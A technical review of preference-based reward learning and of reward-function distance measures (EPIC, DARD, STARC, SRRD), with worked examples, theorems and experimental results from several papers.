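In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) objected to the work of labelling every state and instead used comparisons between pairs of imagined trajectories. These trajectories come from the agent's ordinary planning, so queries need no separate optimisation. In a maze with image observations, the method succeeded 25% of the time, or 69% when it started with ten demonstrations, while a method without a dynamics model never succeeded. All the preferences came from a program that made no mistakes. The agent also acts in the environment while its reward model is still learning, so the method lacks ReQueST's main safeguard.

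Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative independent test in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, where they reimplemented ReQueST in Car Racing with a real user. Generating each 50-step query took over three minutes. The best model needed 75 queries, so the user had to wait about four hours in addition to roughly 100 minutes of labelling.

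Kazantzidis and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a person who drove around inside the learned simulator for five minutes, leaving the road on purpose at times. By their measure, the clips were much more diverse than ReQueST's (25.6 against 14.4). The final agent also earned more reward than ReQueST's, though the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.06), and it drove on the grass about as often. This method clearly saves time, but a person covers only the situations that occur to them, whereas searching for the highest-reward queries can turn up mistakes that nobody thought of. The researchers suggested adding a few rounds of optimised queries at the end, which seems sensible for this reason.

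Their full method asks the user to compare two generated clips and say whether each is safe, which gives some evidence on whether people can judge such scenes. Two people reviewed the same 600 pairs, and both skipped 172 of them, partly because of visual glitches and ambiguous behaviour. When both answered and at least one clip was unsafe, they disagreed in only 6 of 293 cases. This is reassuring for grass, which is easy to recognise. But the agent's safety broke down when the researchers deliberately corrupted more than about 15% of the answers involving unsafe clips.

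*RENEW* (2026) uses human feedback to train the simulator instead of the reward model, by asking people which clip follows the right dynamics. It gives the example of a maze agent whose simulator lets it teleport through walls. A person who compares clips by how well the agent does may prefer the one with teleporting, because the agent reaches the goal faster, and this reinforces the simulator's error. ReQueST doesn't correct its simulator this way, since its labels change only the reward model.

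In robotics, AI models have begun to replace people in judging imagined behaviour. In *Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues generate several possible futures from the same images, actions and instruction, then compare them to improve the simulator. The comparisons are based on visual accuracy and on feedback from models that assess task progress. A survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), cites several other papers from the same year on scoring the output of robot simulators. Rahtz and colleagues named a real robotics task as an important next test for ReQueST, and Kazantzidis and colleagues still listed real hardware as future work for their own method in 2026.

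## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Rahtz and colleagues chose the settings of their reward model by watching how well the agent performed. This is the usual test, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. If the agent performs badly, the test can't show whether the reward function or the training is at fault.

A good result can also mislead. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward model, which correctly ranks A highest, ranks C above B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and nobody notices the mistake. If something blocks the way to A after deployment, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

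EPIC instead compares the reward functions directly. This is difficult because two functions can assign very different rewards and still lead to the same behaviour.

### Shaping and the two steps of EPIC

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which programmers use to give an agent hints on the way to a distant goal. They pick a number Φ(*s*), called the potential, for each state *s*. For every step from *s* to *s′*, they then add this to the reward:

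γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. Over a long trajectory, the potential of each state is added when the agent enters it and subtracted when the agent leaves, so only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change where it started. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping never changes the optimal policies. Any other added term changes the optimal policies for some reward function and some environment.

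Gleave and colleagues therefore call two reward functions equivalent if some positive number λ and some potential Φ satisfy

R_B(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = λR_A(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

for every transition. Equivalent functions have the same optimal policies wherever the agent starts and however the environment responds to its actions. A sensible distance between them is 0.

EPIC, short for "Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison", achieves this in two steps. It begins by replacing each reward function with a canonical form, from which all shaping has dropped out:

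C(R)(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + E[γR(*s′*, A, S′) − R(*s*, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E stands for the average over a random action A and two random states S and S′, drawn independently. The term R(*s*, A, S′) gives the average reward for leaving *s*. If shaping has lowered every reward for leaving *s* by Φ(*s*), it has also lowered this average by Φ(*s*), so subtracting the average cancels the change. The term with *s′* does the same for the state the agent arrives in, and the last term removes constants.

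EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a coverage distribution, which sets how much each transition counts. The Pearson distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive λ doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

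A world with two states, X and Y, and a single action is small enough to check by hand. The discount is 0.5, all distributions are uniform, and the original function gives a reward of 1 for arriving at Y. The shaped version uses a potential of 0 at X and 2 at Y.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
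| Y to X | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Pearson distance between the two reward columns is 0.38, although the functions are equivalent. To get the canonical form of the shaped reward for going from Y to X, we start with that reward, −2. The average shaped reward for leaving X is 1, so we add half of that. The average for leaving Y is −1, so we subtract it. The overall average is 0, so it changes nothing, and the result is −2 + 0.5 + 1 = −0.5. The original function has the same canonical value here and in every other row, so the EPIC distance is 0.

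### What a small distance guarantees

The main theorem of the paper, Theorem 4.9, connects the distance with regret, which is the reward an agent loses by pursuing the wrong function. Suppose R_A is the true reward function and an agent follows the optimal policy for R_B. If there are finitely many states and actions, its regret is at most

16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards. The constant K depends on the coverage distribution. For every transition, K times its weight in that distribution must be at least the probability that either optimal policy makes the transition at any given time. If an optimal policy uses a transition with no weight, no K is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply.

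The theorem is useful because it covers environments in which nobody has tested an agent, provided the coverage distribution is suitable for them. As the distance between the reward functions approaches 0, the regret does too.

At larger distances, the guarantee can be very loose. A uniform coverage distribution always works if K is the number of states squared times the number of actions. With 9 states and 5 actions, K is 405, and with a discount of 0.99 the factor 16K/(1 − γ) is 648,000. The returns of two policies there can't differ by more than 200 times the largest single reward, so this worst-case bound is informative only for distances below 0.01. A coverage distribution that resembles the optimal policies' behaviour gives a smaller K, but finding those policies requires the heavy computation that EPIC avoids.

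EPIC distance also gives no lower bound on regret. If an environment moves to a random state whatever action the agent takes, all policies earn the same return on average, so even optimizing the opposite reward function causes no regret.

### Tests against two rival measures

Since the bound is so loose, the practical case for EPIC depends on the experiments. In one, Gleave and colleagues compared hand-written reward functions on a 3×3 grid. Two of them, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves in the direction it chooses. If the agent may slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour that loses 1 point to avoid risking a fall that loses 4. From rollouts without slipping, one could conclude that the two functions are equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

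Gleave and colleagues had no established measure to compare with EPIC, so they devised two. One correlates the total rewards of episodes. The other searches for the equivalent version of one function that is nearest to the other. They tested all three measures on pairs of equivalent reward functions for an agent that moves along a line towards a central point. EPIC gave distances below 0.001. The episode measure gave 0.56 for one pair, because shaping changes an episode's total reward by an amount that depends on the random starting point. The search measure gave 0.58 because its search didn't get close enough to the best match.

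EPIC was also fast to compute. A rough version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds. The search measure took 31 hours according to the paper's main text, but a little over 8 according to its table of running times. Training policies for the same comparisons would have taken about 4 hours.

The most realistic test used PointMaze, where the agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained four reward models on data generated from the true reward function. One learned from reward labels and another from comparisons between clips. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward function from expert demonstrations while training a policy. Gleave and colleagues measured each model's distance from the true function under three coverage distributions: random exploration, an expert's behaviour and a mixture of the two. They also trained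 new policies on each model, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to 0 are better.

| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
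| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Leaving Mirage aside, the distance separates the good models from the bad ones in both mazes, but it doesn't rank the good ones reliably. The model trained on comparisons is farther from the true reward than the one trained on labels, yet it did better in the new maze, even better than the true reward. Four learned models in two clear groups are not much evidence for a general rule. EPIC depended less on the coverage distribution than the other measures. Its distance for any learned model varied by less than a factor of two. The search measure put the states-only AIRL model 96 times as far from the true reward as the comparison model under random exploration, but only twice as far under the expert's behaviour.

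### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward function to make the measures underestimate its distance from the true reward. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, and the expert has no reason to go there.

Mirage has the smallest distance of the five imperfect functions when measured on random exploration. Its distance is 0.017, about half the 0.036 of the model trained on labels. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.003 to 0.035, but still falls just below the other model's estimate. Mirage's distance is almost zero when measured on the expert's behaviour. Yet policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.5 for policies trained on the other model, because they learned to go to the wrong place.

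The calculation is correct, and the two functions do agree almost perfectly on the transitions that random exploration produces. But an optimal policy goes where the reward is highest, even if that is only one place out of a thousand. The theorem accounts for this through K, which becomes huge when a policy spends its time where the coverage distribution has almost no weight.

The mixture exposed the flaw in Mirage because the expert often led the agent around the wall and the random actions then made it stray. But the expert had trained on the true reward function, which a reward learner doesn't have. And people who didn't build the flaw in themselves don't know whether their mixture reaches the states where it appears. ReQueST's reward-maximising queries at least search for such states, whereas EPIC averages over whatever transitions someone has collected.

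EPIC also needs a reference reward function to compare a learned one with. Benchmarks have a true reward function, but most real tasks don't. Gleave and colleagues suggested carefully building a stand-in from a large set of human data. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward function, then a model's distance from the true function is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. They also suggested grouping reward models trained by different methods, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be right. That seems a weaker check, since models trained on similar feedback can share a mistake.

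### Reward models that fail on retraining

The policies trained alongside the AIRL reward models did well in the original maze, scoring −5.4 and −5.1, but policies trained from scratch on the finished models scored about −27 and −31. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure in their Atari experiment.

McKinney, Krueger, Gleave and colleagues (2023) studied this failure in reward models trained on comparisons, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of feedback, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million. With more practice, the original agent performed better, but new agents trained on the frozen reward model performed worse.

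McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that a skilled agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model is trained on few examples of how to get from bad behaviour to good. The model would then give poor guidance to a new agent, which starts out behaving badly. In their simpler grid environments, however, longer practice did not clearly increase failures.

In one such grid, the agent should stay in the inner of two rooms. Single reward networks sometimes gave high rewards by accident in the outer room, which the original agent had seldom visited. Many new agents trained on single networks did much worse than the original, and some earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because averaging lowered the accidental high rewards. The original agent performed about the same with single and averaged networks,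 so its performance would not have revealed the difference.

Retraining is still a rollout test, with the heavy computation and ambiguities that EPIC was designed to avoid. Its advantage over EPIC with a fixed coverage distribution is that the new agent looks for high rewards by itself, so retraining would have caught Mirage.

### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC's canonical form draws its two random states independently, so it includes the reward for jumping from any state to any other. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, objected that this requires evaluating a learned reward model on transitions such as a home robot teleporting across a room. The model was never trained on such transitions, so its output for them is arbitrary.

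They demonstrated the effect with a simulated robot arm. Under random exploration, a model trained on comparisons had a slightly smaller EPIC distance from the true reward (0.165) than one trained on reward labels (0.182). But the policy trained on the first model earned 32.8, while the policy trained on the second earned 82.3, so EPIC ranked the models in the wrong order. A third model, trained on randomly combined states that included impossible jumps, had an EPIC distance of only 0.027, which supports the diagnosis.

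Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose next states that could plausibly follow. It put the two reward models in the right order, with distances of 0.064 for comparisons and 0.050 for labels. However, DARD assumes the environment will keep working the same way after deployment. EPIC deliberately includes impossible transitions, because a change in the environment could make them possible. How much a disagreement about those transitions matters depends on how much the environment may change. DARD also works badly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as Wulfe and colleagues found in PointMaze.

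In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), again with Gleave as a co-author, made a more fundamental criticism. They call a distance sound if it limits regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies' returns. They proved that neither EPIC nor any distance built in a similar way is sound in any environment.

This only appears to contradict Theorem 4.9. The theorem limits regret relative to the size of the rewards, and large rewards may have no effect on the total reward an agent can get. Suppose one function gives 0.001 for entering a room and another gives −0.001, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. Now suppose both also give 1 for the same impossible jump. If the coverage distribution includes that jump, it dominates the correlation, and the EPIC distance is close to 0. An agent that optimizes the wrong function still loses all the reward it could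 have gained. The theorem holds because this loss is tiny compared with a reward of 1. Skalse and colleagues argue convincingly that regret should be measured as a share of what the agent could have gained, since the absolute figure depends on an arbitrary scale.

Their own family of distances, STARC, removes shaping and any other difference between rewards that doesn't affect an action's expected reward in the given environment. STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so this regret is low if and only if the distance is small. In a test with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC.

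These guarantees apply to one environment at a time, whereas EPIC's bound was supposed to carry over to new ones. Skalse and colleagues reply that people can calculate the distance for whichever environment they care about, which works if they know the environment in advance. The distance is also hard to estimate outside small environments. On a simulated robot arm, their estimate of the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.9, though the correct value is 0. Their estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.7, so the ranking was sensible even though the values were inaccurate.

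In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) addressed a practical problem: researchers often have rewards for only a few transitions. A 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. EPIC's averages then lack most of their terms, and the shaping no longer cancels. In an example with eight states, the canonical reward should have been 0 however the researchers shaped the function. With a third of the transitions missing, its standard deviation over 1,000 trials was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36.

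Their distance, SRRD, adds more averages so that the shaping cancels better among the transitions observed. They tested it by identifying which agent a reward function came from, in 28 combinations of task and type of reward. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24. This accuracy is useful for sorting reward functions, but it doesn't show that SRRD would detect a dangerous one. Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of the comparison. They objected that it requires estimating how much reward a policy will earn from each state, which can take about as much computation as the training that direct comparison is supposed to replace.

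### Reward models for language models

Reward models for chatbots typically score a whole reply, and researchers check them with benchmarks. Nyanhongo and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Lambert and colleagues that covers communication, safety and reasoning. A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good policy. As Skalse and colleagues point out, training a policy on the reward model causes distribution shift, so a model that is accurate on a test set may not stay accurate.

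McKinney and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and colleagues, whose reward model for a language model became worse at predicting which of two replies people would prefer as its scores for the replies rose. Training steers a chatbot towards high-scoring replies, so average accuracy can overstate how well the reward model will guide it.

In 2025, Nyanhongo and colleagues still described applying reward distances to language models as future work. They proposed separate distances for criteria such as bias, safety and reasoning. Part of EPIC would be unnecessary for a reward model that scores only complete replies, since there are no intermediate steps to shape. But adding the same amount to the score of every reply to one prompt doesn't change which reply is best, so a fair comparison of two such models would have to subtract each prompt's average score first. The result would still depend on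 which replies the comparison included.
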